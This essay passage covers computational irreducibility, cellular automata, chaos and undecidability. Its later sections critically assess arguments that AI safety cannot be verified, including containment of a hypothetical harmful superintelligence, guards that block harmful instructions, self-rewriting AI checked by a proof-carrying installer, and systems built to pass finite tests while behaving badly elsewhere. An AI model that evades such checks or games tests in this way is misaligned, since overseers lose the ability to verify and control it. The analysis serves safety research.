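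The last step is the claim that irreducible systems are common. Researchers had shown how to build universal computers out of several cellular automata, electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and gases of hard spheres with obstacles. Wolfram admitted that these constructions are arcane and that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only in them. He proposed as the paper's "thesis" that irreducibility is common, and supported this by pointing out that scientists study many systems only by simulation. This shows that people have found few shortcuts so far. For automata that look random, he wrote only that most "are expected to be" irreducible.

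Later writers sometimes present the conjecture as a theorem. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) state that mathematicians have proved the output of most dynamical systems to be computationally irreducible. The theorems they mean concern the length of descriptions. For example, fewer than one in a thousand binary strings have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. But a short description, such as "apply this rule a million times", can take a long time to carry out.

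### Rule 90 and Rule 30

The simplest examples are Wolfram's 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are live (1) or dead (0). A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule lists the outcome for each. The rule's number is its eight outcomes read as a binary number, so the rule with outcomes 00011110 is Rule 30.

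Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. From a single live cell, the rows go 1, 101, 10001, 1010101, 100000001. A cell is live if an odd number of routes lead to it from the first cell, where a route moves one place left or right at each step. The number of routes with *n* steps, *k* of them to the right, is the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. These routes end 2*k* − *n* places to the right of the start.

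A nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas shows how to tell whether the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*) is odd without calculating it. The coefficient is odd exactly when the binary form of *n* has a 1 in every place where the binary form of *k* has a 1. For example, 6 is 110 in binary and 2 is 010, so C(6, 2) = 15 is odd. C(6, 3) = 20 is even because 3 is 011 and 110 has a 0 in the last place. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) uses the theorem to study several automata.

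The test is just as easy for large numbers. One million has 20 binary digits, and the digit in the place worth 262,144 is a 1. The coefficient for *k* = 262,144 is therefore odd, so the cell 475,712 places to the left of the start is live after a million steps. Simulating the pattern that far would mean updating about a trillion cells. The shortcut also works for other starting rows, because under Rule 90 the pattern from several live cells is the separate patterns laid over one another, with a cell live if an odd number of them make it live.

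Rule 30 looks almost as simple as Rule 90. A cell is live at the next step if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is live, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is live. Starting from a single live cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. Because of the "at least one" condition, overlaying the patterns from separate live cells doesn't give the combined pattern, so the method for Rule 90 doesn't work here. The column below the first cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and looks random as far as anyone has computed it.

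In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for solving each of three problems about this column, and said he had wondered about all three for more than 35 years (Wolfram 2019, *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*). The problems ask whether the column never becomes periodic, whether live and dead cells occur equally often on average, and whether computing its *n*th cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to *n* (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*). The third problem comes closest to irreducibility, since a shortcut like the one for Rule 90 would take effort in proportion to the number of digits in *n*.

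Das (2022), in *Rule 30*, claimed to have settled whether the centre column is periodic, but Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, still treated the problem as open in September 2026. Condrey's preprint shows that no column can become permanently live or permanently dead if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of live cells. If all those live cells lie within 100 places of the centre, the centre cell can keep its first value for at most 102 rows. No one has proved that a longer repeating cycle is impossible, even one that alternates between live and dead.

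The frequency of live cells can be much easier to determine across random starting rows than for a single run. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if a fair coin decides each cell of the starting row, then every later cell is live with probability one half. Rule 30 keeps or reverses the left neighbour's state depending on the other two cells, and since that state is a fair coin toss, the result is too. The proof doesn't cover the starting row with a single live cell.

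Some parts of the Rule 30 pattern can be predicted without simulating every step. Nersissian studies its diagonals, which collect the cells at a fixed distance from the edge of the pattern. The eighth cell in from the right edge repeats every 32 steps, and three binary digit tests give its value at any step. But the periods grow without limit as the diagonals go deeper. The centre of row *n* lies *n* places in from the edge, so the centre cell of each new row is on a deeper diagonal, and finding that diagonal's formula may take as much work as simulating it.

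### Chaos and the logistic map

People often explain surprising behaviour by calling a system *chaotic*, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones. Wolfram expected many chaotic systems to be irreducible too. But a system can be chaotic and still have a shortcut. The *logistic map* is a standard example. It starts from a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

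*x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

If *x*₀ = sin² *θ*, then 1 − *x*₀ = cos² *θ*, and the next value is 4 sin² *θ* cos² *θ*, which equals sin² 2*θ*. Each step therefore doubles the angle, and the value after *n* steps is

*x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √*x*₀)

Suppose the starting angle is exactly one seventh of a half-turn. Doubling it a million times multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Since sin² repeats every half-turn, the value after a million steps is sin² of two sevenths of a half-turn, which can be found without computing the steps in between.

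The same formula explains why the map is chaotic. If the angle is written as a binary fraction of a half-turn, each doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point no longer matters because sin² repeats every half-turn. After 40 steps the first 40 digits have gone, so someone who measured the starting angle to 40 binary digits knows nothing about the result. Predicting each further step requires one more digit of the starting angle. Two runs that start from 0.3 and 0.300000001 are unrelated after about thirty steps.

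Chaos makes prediction hard because information about the starting state is missing. Better measurement helps a little, since ten more binary digits extend the prediction by ten steps. Irreducibility is a problem of computation, and it remains even when the starting state is known exactly, as it is for Rule 30 with a single live cell. A real system may have both problems. A computer that rounds off each step of the logistic map also soon departs from the map's closed-form solution, because the rounding errors keep doubling, so the formula can't predict the computer's later output.

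### Attempts at a definition

Wolfram's idea is often stated as the claim that reaching step *n* requires going through every earlier step. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that almost nothing satisfies this claim if it is taken literally. For example, a program could run the mirror image of Rule 30 and reverse the final row. It would never produce the intermediate rows of Rule 30, but it would save no work.

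A definition based on speed alone has to compare programs that each work for every *n*, because for any particular step there is a very fast program that simply prints the right answer. Running times also depend on the kind of computer. Checking whether a word reads the same backwards takes a time proportional to the square of its length on a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with one tape, but proportional to its length on a machine with two. Constant factors mean little, because a larger machine can always do several steps of a smaller one at once, so the definition should compare how the time grows with *n*.

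Simulating the first *n* rows of an automaton that starts from one live cell takes about *n*² cell updates. Some rules, such as 90 and 158, produce rows so regular that a program can write out row *n* directly in time proportional to *n*. Nobody knows a method like this for Rules 30 and 110.

Zwirn and Delahaye define an automaton as irreducible if every program that computes row *n* for all *n* also produces, in the right order, data from which a fixed second program could quickly recover each earlier row. They prove that no program for such an automaton can be faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. If one were, combining it with the second program would recover each row along the way and so give a step-by-step simulation faster than the best one.

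Under the 2011 definition, the second program has much less time than an average step of the simulation takes, which for Rule 30 is too little even to write out a row. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) allows it about as long as a step. It also separates functions that require the whole path for every *n* from functions that require it for infinitely many *n*. Without this distinction, a function could escape the definition by having an easy answer at every even step.

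Zwirn also considers 3ⁿ, which a program can compute without working out most of the earlier powers, since 3¹⁰⁰ is the square of 3⁵⁰, which is the square of 3²⁵. The 2011 paper listed the very similar 2ⁿ, in decimal, among its candidates for irreducibility, which is a good reason for caution about the others. Nobody has proved that any particular function meets the definition, and Zwirn's *Explaining Emergence* (2023) calls the existence of irreducible functions an open mathematical problem. There is no such proof even for Rule 110, although Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that it is a universal computer.

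### What complexity theory proves

Zwirn's definition of irreducibility requires every program that computes a result to follow nearly the same path, which is a stronger condition than slowness. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, has proofs only about slowness.

*Bounded halting* is the problem of deciding whether a given program, on a given input, stops within *k* steps. Running the program answers the question in about *k* steps. Suppose a predictor were always right and always took far fewer than *k* steps. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code. If the predictor predicts that the program will stop within *k* steps, the program loops for ever. If it predicts that the program won't, the program stops at once, still within the limit because the predictor was so quick. The predictor is wrong in both cases,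 so no such predictor exists.

The limit *k* takes few binary digits to write, only 20 for one million and 30 for one billion. In the worst cases, the time needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of digits. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Zwirn and Delahaye derive a related result, that no improvement can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor that grows very slowly, roughly as the square of the logarithm of the running time.

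These proofs make precise the central step of Wolfram's argument, that no method predicts every program much faster than running it. But the contrary program is built to defeat a predictor, so the proofs don't show whether an ordinary program, or an ordinary starting row of an automaton, is one of the hard cases.

Wolfram's 1985 argument assumes that a universal automaton can imitate any computation without slowing it down too much. Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal used an exponentially slow construction, so it did not by itself rule out predicting Rule 110 far faster than it runs. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster construction and used it to show that predicting Rule 110 is *P-complete*.

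P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 from a given row is in P when *t* is no larger than the input, because simulation takes at most about *t*² updates. "Complete" means that a program can quickly translate any other problem in P into a question about Rule 110. A method that predicted Rule 110 extremely fast by sharing the work among many processors would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in P extremely fast in the same way. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, because some problems seem to consist of steps that each need the result of an earlier one. For Rule 90, by contrast, a thousand processors could use Lucas's test to work out a thousand cells at once.

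P-completeness is good evidence that dividing the work among many processors cannot drastically speed up the prediction of Rule 110, but it relies on the unproved belief that some problems in P cannot be sped up in this way. It does not rule out a single processor predicting Rule 110 in, say, *t*¹·⁵ updates instead of *t*². Like bounded halting, it also concerns the hardest starting rows. Other rows are easy to predict, such as a row with no live cells.

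### Hashlife

Programs can often skip steps without anybody understanding the pattern. In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published an algorithm for Life, now called Hashlife, that does this by reusing earlier results. Influence in Life travels at most one cell per step, so nothing outside a square of 16 by 16 cells can reach its central 8 by 8 cells within four steps. The program works out what those central cells will be after four steps, stores the answer, and looks it up whenever the same arrangement of cells appears in a square of that size, at any place or time.

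The program uses the stored answers to work out larger squares. For a 32 by 32 square, it looks up nine overlapping 16 by 16 squares, combines their results into four new squares, and looks those up too. This gives the central 16 by 16 cells after eight steps. Each doubling of the square's size adds at most thirteen look-ups and doubles the number of steps the program jumps ahead. With a square about a million cells across, it jumps ahead 262,144 steps.

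Looking up stored results helps only if squares recur. They do in a glider gun, a pattern that sends out a glider every 30 steps, and Hashlife can jump billions of steps ahead on patterns like this. In a disorderly pattern most squares are new, so the program mostly fills its memory. Hashlife's results are exact in both cases. Watching a complicated pattern for a long time without finding a formula doesn't show that predicting it requires computing every step.

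A more modest speedup is possible even for Rule 110. Israeli and Goldenfeld found in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that many blocks of cells can't occur once the automaton has run for a while. A program that handles blocks of 21 cells at a time can drop the impossible ones, which shrinks its table of outcomes to about 3 per cent of its full size. But this makes the program faster only by a constant factor, and Wolfram calls such speedups superficial.

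### Coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether coarse features of an automaton can be predictable when its details are not, much as people who predict traffic aren't trying to predict the position of every car. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, whose value was a fixed function of the cells in the block. They then looked for a rule that could update the coarse row without using the original cells.

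Let *A* be the original rule, *B* the coarse rule and *P* the replacement of blocks by coarse cells. For every starting row, the rules must satisfy

*P*(*A* applied *N* times to the row) = *B* applied once to *P*(row)

In words, running the detailed system and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the coarse system. If this holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of them. The condition can be checked with a finite test, because a block's state after *N* steps depends only on its own starting state and those of the blocks on either side. Whenever two sets of three adjacent blocks look the same after simplification, their outcomes must also look the same after simplification. If the simplified outcomes ever differ, the simplification has discarded information needed to predict the next coarse state.

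Rule 128 is a simple example of a rule that keeps its form when coarse-grained. Under this rule, a cell stays live only if both its neighbours are live. The cells can be grouped into blocks of two, with a block counted as live only if both its cells are live. After two steps, a cell is live only if it and the two cells on each side of it were all live at the start. Both cells of a block are therefore live only if all six cells in that block and its two neighbouring blocks were live. The blocks thus follow Rule 128 too, with one coarse step for every two original steps. For example, a run of ten live cells that fills five blocks shrinks to two cells after four steps, leaving one live block after two coarse steps.

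Not every simplification works. After two steps of Rule 90, each cell in a block is live if exactly one of the corresponding cells in the two neighbouring blocks was live. Suppose again that a coarse cell is live if both its cells are. With 11 on the left and 00 on the right, the block between them becomes 11, which is live. With 11 on the left and 01 on the right, it becomes 10, which is dead. The condition fails because 00 and 01 both count as dead but lead to different coarse outcomes. If a coarse cell is instead live when exactly one of its two cells is, the condition holds and the coarse rule is Rule 90.

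Israeli and Goldenfeld searched through block sizes and simplifications and managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary rules. With blocks of four cells and coarse cells that are either live or dead, each rule has 65,534 simplifications to try. They failed with 16 rules, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right exchanged, live and dead exchanged, or both. They suspect that they failed because of limited computing power, and they have numerical evidence that coarse-graining becomes easier with larger blocks, but nobody has shown that it works for Rule 30.

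The successes vary in how informative they are. Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random, but when its cells are grouped into blocks of three, the fully live blocks follow Rule 128 exactly. Predicting how long a large live region will last therefore requires tracking only those blocks. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves forward if the next place is empty. When its cells are grouped into blocks of two, a coarse system that records only the number of cars in each block predicts where the jams will be.

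Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that their simplest result for Rule 110, which is universal, is trivial. The rule never produces the block 01010, although a starting row may contain it, so a coarse system that records only whether each block is 01010 will find none after the first coarse step. They found a better case in a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, devised by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its coarse version has four states and never changes. It records three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. Their earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, also describes a system in which Rule 110 runs side by side with Rule 128, which is easy to predict.

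In the letter they call Rule 110 irreducible, and in the longer paper they call it undecidable and use the two words interchangeably. Their reason is that no finite computation can predict the long-run behaviour of an irreducible system. But the two words mean different things. The state of a system after a million steps is always decidable, because anyone can run it for a million steps. Irreducibility is about whether there is a faster way to find that state. Undecidability arises for questions with no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever stop growing. Wolfram's paper gives an example of the difference. An automaton with a fixed, finite number of cells must eventually repeat a state, so its fate is always decidable, but finding it may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of cells.

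### When a failure is a coarse feature

The results for Rules 146 and 184 show that a hazard can be predictable even when the system's details are not. This requires a coarse description that distinguishes harmful states from harmless ones and follows a rule that doesn't depend on the details it leaves out. People must also be able to measure the coarse state.

The pressure in a boiler meets these conditions well. Sornette and Osorio use a similar example, the air in an office. Each cubic metre contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air's pressure still follows from its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas. An engineer who knows what pressure the boiler's walls can withstand doesn't need to follow any molecules. This coarse rule is approximate, unlike those of Israeli and Goldenfeld, but its errors are tiny because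 the effects of so many molecules average out.

The alarm failure in Ohio, by contrast, depended on a gap of milliseconds, which determined whether two processes wrote to the same data at once. A description that recorded only the number of alarms per minute would not have distinguished the afternoon of the failure from a harmless one. Engineers can't choose a coarse description just because its rule is convenient; it must also distinguish the states that lead to harm from those that don't. In Rule 90, if a block of two live cells were dangerous, a coarse system that tracks only whether each block has exactly one live cell could not distinguish it from an empty block.

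A coarse description can seem to meet the conditions and still fail, as the fuselage of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 shows. Engineers judged a fuselage by the number of times it had been pressurised. This count left out the effects of salt water and bad glue, and the fuselage failed well before reaching the number of cycles that the test section had survived. In an automaton with small blocks, a computer can find such an omission by checking every combination of blocks. Nobody has a complete list of a fuselage's states to check, so engineers learn that the description is incomplete when two cases it treats as alike turn out differently.

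## Undecidability

Running an irreducible system for long enough will produce any later state, but it may not settle whether a given event will ever happen. For example, watching a program run for a year doesn't reveal whether it will ever stop. A class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Several researchers have argued that the safety of advanced AI is undecidable, and that nobody can therefore ever guarantee it.

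### The halting problem

The oldest example is the halting problem. Suppose a program, H, could read the text of any program and an input for it, and always print correctly whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D loops forever, and if H prints "never stops", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H prints, so H is wrong and no such program can exist. The proof about bounded halting used the same argument with a time limit.

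Running a program and waiting can confirm that it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will. Reasoning settles many of the cases where a program never stops. For example, a program that starts from 0, keeps adding 2 and stops at the first odd number will run for ever. But another program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove or disprove the conjecture since 1742.

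### Rice's theorem

Safety engineers usually care less about whether a program stops than about what it does. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to nearly every question of this kind. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything at all. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which an algorithm can check by counting the lines.

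The proof turns questions about halting into questions about the property. Suppose the property is that a program never commands a certain valve to open. For any program M and input *w*, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, simulates M on *w* and, if M halts, commands the valve to open. The new program therefore opens the valve if and only if M halts on *w*. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens the valve would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof for other properties is the same, with a suitable program in place of the one that opens the valve.

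### Particles and magnets

In theory, physical systems can also raise undecidable questions. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), Cristopher Moore showed that a particle moving in three dimensions can simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time.

The digits of two numbers can store the machine's tape. The binary digits of *y* list the symbols from the machine's current cell to the right, and the digits of *x* list those to its left, nearest first. If the tape is 0 1 1 0 1 and the machine is at the middle cell, then *y* = 0.101 and *x* = 0.10. When the machine moves one cell to the right, *y* loses its first digit and *x* gains it, so that *y* = 0.01 and *x* = 0.110. Arithmetically, *y* doubles and drops its whole part, while *x* halves and gains half of the digit that *y* lost. Writing a symbol changes one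 digit, and a few more digits can record the machine's internal state. Each step of the machine therefore moves the point (*x*, *y*) within a square by simple stretching and squeezing, and Moore described how a moving particle could carry out such steps.

The particle then reaches a certain region only if the machine stops, so no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the particle will ever get there. In the logistic map, which also doubles a number at each step, the only obstacle was imperfect knowledge of the starting angle. Someone who knows the exact starting point of Moore's particle can calculate its position after any given number of steps, but has no general method for finding out where it will end up.

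Mile Gu and colleagues showed in *More Really Is Different* (2009) that some questions about the *Ising lattice*, a standard model of a magnet, are undecidable. The lattice is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and its energy depends on how neighbouring magnets are aligned. Gu and colleagues showed how to choose the interactions between the magnets so that the lowest-energy arrangement records the history of a cellular automaton. Large-scale properties, such as the average direction of the magnets, then depend on what the automaton does in the long run. Since some automata are universal computers, no algorithm can work out these properties for every infinite lattice from a description of its interactions.

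Moore's result requires a particle whose position is defined to unlimited precision, and Gu's requires an infinite lattice. A Turing machine can travel a billion cells in a billion steps, so the fate of Moore's particle may depend on the billionth digit of its starting position. No real particle has a position defined so finely, and even a tiny disturbance would disrupt the calculation. If a computer simulates the particle with a fixed number of digits, the simulated particle has a finite number of possible states and must eventually repeat one, like Wolfram's automata with a fixed number of cells. In a finite version of Gu's problem with 300 magnets, someone could in principle compare the energies of all 2³⁰⁰ arrangements. That is far too many to check in practice, so the finite problem may be intractable, but it is not undecidable.

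### Predicting whether a program will do harm

In the peer-reviewed article *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a control program that reads the AI's program R and its input D, which describes the state of the world. The control program must prevent R from running if this would harm people and allow it otherwise, so it has to determine correctly, for every R and D, whether harm would follow.

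Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no control program can always predict harm correctly. They use a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I in isolation, then harms people if and only if T halts. As in the valve argument, a control program that always predicted correctly would solve the halting problem.

The proof rules out a method that predicts correctly in every case, but a guard need not predict whether T will stop. It can let HaltHarm run and block the harmful instruction if the program ever reaches it. Web browsers similarly give scripts from unknown websites no means of reading the user's files, so nobody has to work out beforehand whether a script would try. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the article as proof that nobody can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm, but the theorem is about whether a program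 will ever reach its harmful action. Recognising a harmful action at runtime may still be very hard. HaltHarm's harmful step is labelled, whereas an email may do damage only through what its reader does a month later. That difficulty comes mostly from missing facts about the world and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

The theorem is also about all programs, while the article's title is about one kind of machine. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and that its input could contain any program. This makes the theorem relevant to a single machine, because if a machine runs whatever programs it receives, whether it halts is a separate question for each program. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would also satisfy the assumption, and it is easy to determine whether any input would make such a machine do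 harm. If it runs every program it receives and one of its instructions does harm, then some input will make it do harm.

The authors accept that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are rightly confident about most of them. They doubt such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they conclude that any test for harmful machines would at best have a small but positive error rate. However, all the errors could be false alarms. A checker that rejects every program containing the harmful instruction never lets a dangerous one through. It also rejects the versions of HaltHarm in which T never stops, but little is lost by rejecting these harmless programs.

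*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, an article in *PNAS Nexus*, argues more broadly from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI will display undecidable and irreducible behaviour. But as with the Game of Life, expressiveness shows only that someone could set the system up to behave this way.

### Systems that always stop

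Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that developers avoid the undecidability that comes from programs that may run for ever by not building such programs. Their peer-reviewed paper in *Scientific Reports* is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They prove that no verifier can work for arbitrary AI systems, using an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves it. But they think that developers should build systems that they can check, instead of building arbitrary ones and checking them afterwards.

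A forward pass always stops, because it consists of a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2*ᴸ* possible inputs, so a computer could in principle run the network on each one and check the answer. Melo and colleagues assume they are given a *judge*, a function that correctly marks each answer as acceptable or not. They do not address how to write one.

Loops can bring undecidability back. A language model adds tokens until it picks one that marks the end. It may never pick one, so programmers set a maximum length. An *agent*, a program that runs a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, adds a second loop around this one. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest scoring the system with a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward. The penalty makes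 stopping score better than continuing, but only the counter guarantees a stop, because a trained system doesn't always do what scores best.

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable too, which is true only if the inputs are also limited. Take any program M, and write a new program that receives a whole number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and, if M has stopped by then, opens a valve that should stay shut. The new program always stops, and it opens the valve for some *n* if and only if M eventually stops, so no algorithm can determine for every program of this sort whether it is safe on all inputs. Melo and colleagues' example avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length.

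Even then, decidability may be of little practical use, because there can be too many cases to check. For a model that reads 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs is about 470,000 digits long. Melo and colleagues recognise this, and recommend limits that keep the number of cases nearer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would take about 38 years to check 2⁸⁰ cases.

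They also suggest a more practical method that doesn't require checking every input. The system runs the judge on each answer it produces and substitutes a harmless default for any that fails. This works for any model that always stops, and makes the output as safe as the judge is accurate. They stress that a decidable question can have an unwelcome answer, since a system that always stops may do harm before it stops.

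### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that Melo and colleagues dealt with only one fixed system. If an AI can rewrite its own program, a guarantee has to cover everything it may turn into. His paper is a preprint, posted without peer review.

He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. On any one map with a finite number of towns and roads, it is easy to check a statement such as "every town has a road to another town", or any other statement that logicians can express in terms of "every town", "some town" and roads between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it holds on *all* finite maps. For any program, one can write a statement that is true only of maps that record a complete run of the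 program, from start to stop. The program never stops exactly when the opposite statement holds on every finite map, so an algorithm for such statements would solve the halting problem.

In Gumbau Mezquita's argument, each map is a possible configuration of hardware. Checking an AI on one configuration is decidable, as Melo and colleagues say, but checking it on all of them is not. The argument depends on having configurations of every size, but a real system can't grow without limit. An AI that rewrites itself within a terabyte of storage has a finite number of possible versions, so if its inputs and running time are also limited, exhaustive checking could in principle cover every version. The stronger part of Gumbau Mezquita's case is that exhaustive checking couldn't cover even one version in practice. He compares the problem to chess, where every position has a correct answer but there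 are some 10⁴⁴ positions.

He also models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For certain rules, he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. He infers that even if people know a system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be.

His own example shows that the inference fails. He counts a program as "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and his rule replaces each program with one that gives an output for no input except possibly 0, so no successor is safe. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can therefore predict that the next one won't be. The proof depends on the fact that nobody can determine in general whether the present version is safe.

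The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the present version's output for the input 0 is itself a program, and the next version runs this program to the end before it answers anything. The next version then answers its inputs only if the program stops. Knowing that the present version answers every input doesn't help determine whether the program stops.

Instead of letting a system follow such a rule, developers can use an installer that accepts a new version only after checking, line by line, a formal proof of its safety. If the first version is safe and the installer never accepts a faulty proof, every later version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as *proof-carrying code*, and objects that the installer will reject safe changes whose proofs are too long. Those rejections make the system less useful but don't weaken the guarantee. He also points out that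 nothing guarantees the check itself, which is a good reason to keep the installer small and prevent the system from rewriting it.

The installer is also an answer to his argument that only a fully general AI could supervise another, so that each supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. Checking that each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones is simple and always finishes, even if the proof is about a program capable of any computation. Nobody needs to trust whoever found the proof, even though finding it may take great intelligence.

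### Testing a system and reading it

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), another preprint, describes three properties that one might want in a safety check. A *sound* check never passes an unsafe system, a *complete* check never rejects a safe one, and a *tractable* check has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no check can have all three properties for a sufficiently varied class of systems, but that a check can have any two. The second claim holds only for limited systems, such as networks with bounded inputs, because Rice's theorem implies that no check for programs in general can be both sound and complete, however long it runs.

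Agarwal's other argument relies on the fact that a tractable check can try only a finite number of inputs. For example, a system might receive a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is greater than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as safe if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 and one with a threshold of 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers. If no test input falls there, the tests can't distinguish the safe system from the unsafe one.

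This is true of anyone who can only feed the system inputs and watch the outputs. But Agarwal defines a check as something that receives the system itself, and the threshold is the system's only adjustable number, so a check can read it and compare it with 0.05. Gumbau Mezquita's argument about practical testing has the same limitation. For any finite set of tests, he constructs a system that behaves well on all of them and badly on everything else, and then a series of versions that does the same as the set of tests grows. The construction defeats every tester who sees only outputs, but someone who could read the system would not be fooled for long. Reading a network with billions of weights is much harder than reading one threshold, but that is a different kind of difficulty from being unable to see inside the system.

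### From all programs to one program

The theorems of Turing and Rice concern classes of questions. A single yes-or-no question always has an algorithm that answers it correctly, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no", even if nobody knows which. Neither theorem can therefore show that the safety of one particular program is undecidable, let alone unknowable.

People have proved many particular programs correct. One is CompCert, a compiler developed by the computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor, and CompCert comes with a computer-checked proof that the instructions do what the original program specified. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with large numbers of random programs and found that every compiler produced wrong translations, but CompCert's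 errors were confined to parts that the proof didn't cover. Another team proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the work took some 20 person-years.

An operating system is supposed to run for ever, and seL4's proof covers every sequence of requests that programs could make. The team proved this without running through the sequences. They found a set of conditions that hold at the start and showed that every operation preserves them, so the conditions always hold. The same method proves that a program that keeps adding 2 to 0 will only produce even numbers, because an even number plus 2 is always even. But the seL4 team had to assume that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly, and they had an exact specification to prove the program against. Nobody has an exact specification of a harmless answer to an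 arbitrary question.

Großmann admits that the theorems describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but he thinks the worst case is the right one to consider for general guarantees. That is true if "general" means covering every system, because no method works for all of them. But a guarantee that one system is safe on every input is also general, and seL4 has one.

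Gödel's incompleteness theorem comes closer to a result about single programs. Gumbau Mezquita uses it to argue that, for any given set of axioms, some safe systems cannot be proved safe. For example, a program could work through every possible proof from the standard axioms of set theory and stop if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. Stronger axioms do prove it, but someone who doubts the standard axioms has little reason to trust stronger ones. A given set of axioms can therefore leave the behaviour of a particular program undecided. Such programs are usually built for this purpose, and nobody has shown that a rocket's control software or a deployed AI is among them.

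Undecidability rules out a universal checker, one that accepts any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Every real tool gives up at least one of these properties. A Java compiler, for example, rejects a program unless it can confirm that each variable has a value before the program uses it. Some of the rejected programs would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite them until they pass. The limit is a bigger problem for those who must judge programs that others wrote without checking in mind, such as app stores and companies that run whatever code their AI agents produce. They can demand a proof with each program or restrict what programs can do, but they can't expect a tool to separate all the safe programs from all the unsafe ones.

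Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the language models that companies deploy, because these have a fixed maximum input and finite numerical precision. Questions about networks can be undecidable if the networks have unlimited precision or input. An agent that keeps notes in files has far more memory than the model alone, but that memory is still finite. For these systems, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the answer.

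## Whether a trained network can be predicted without running it

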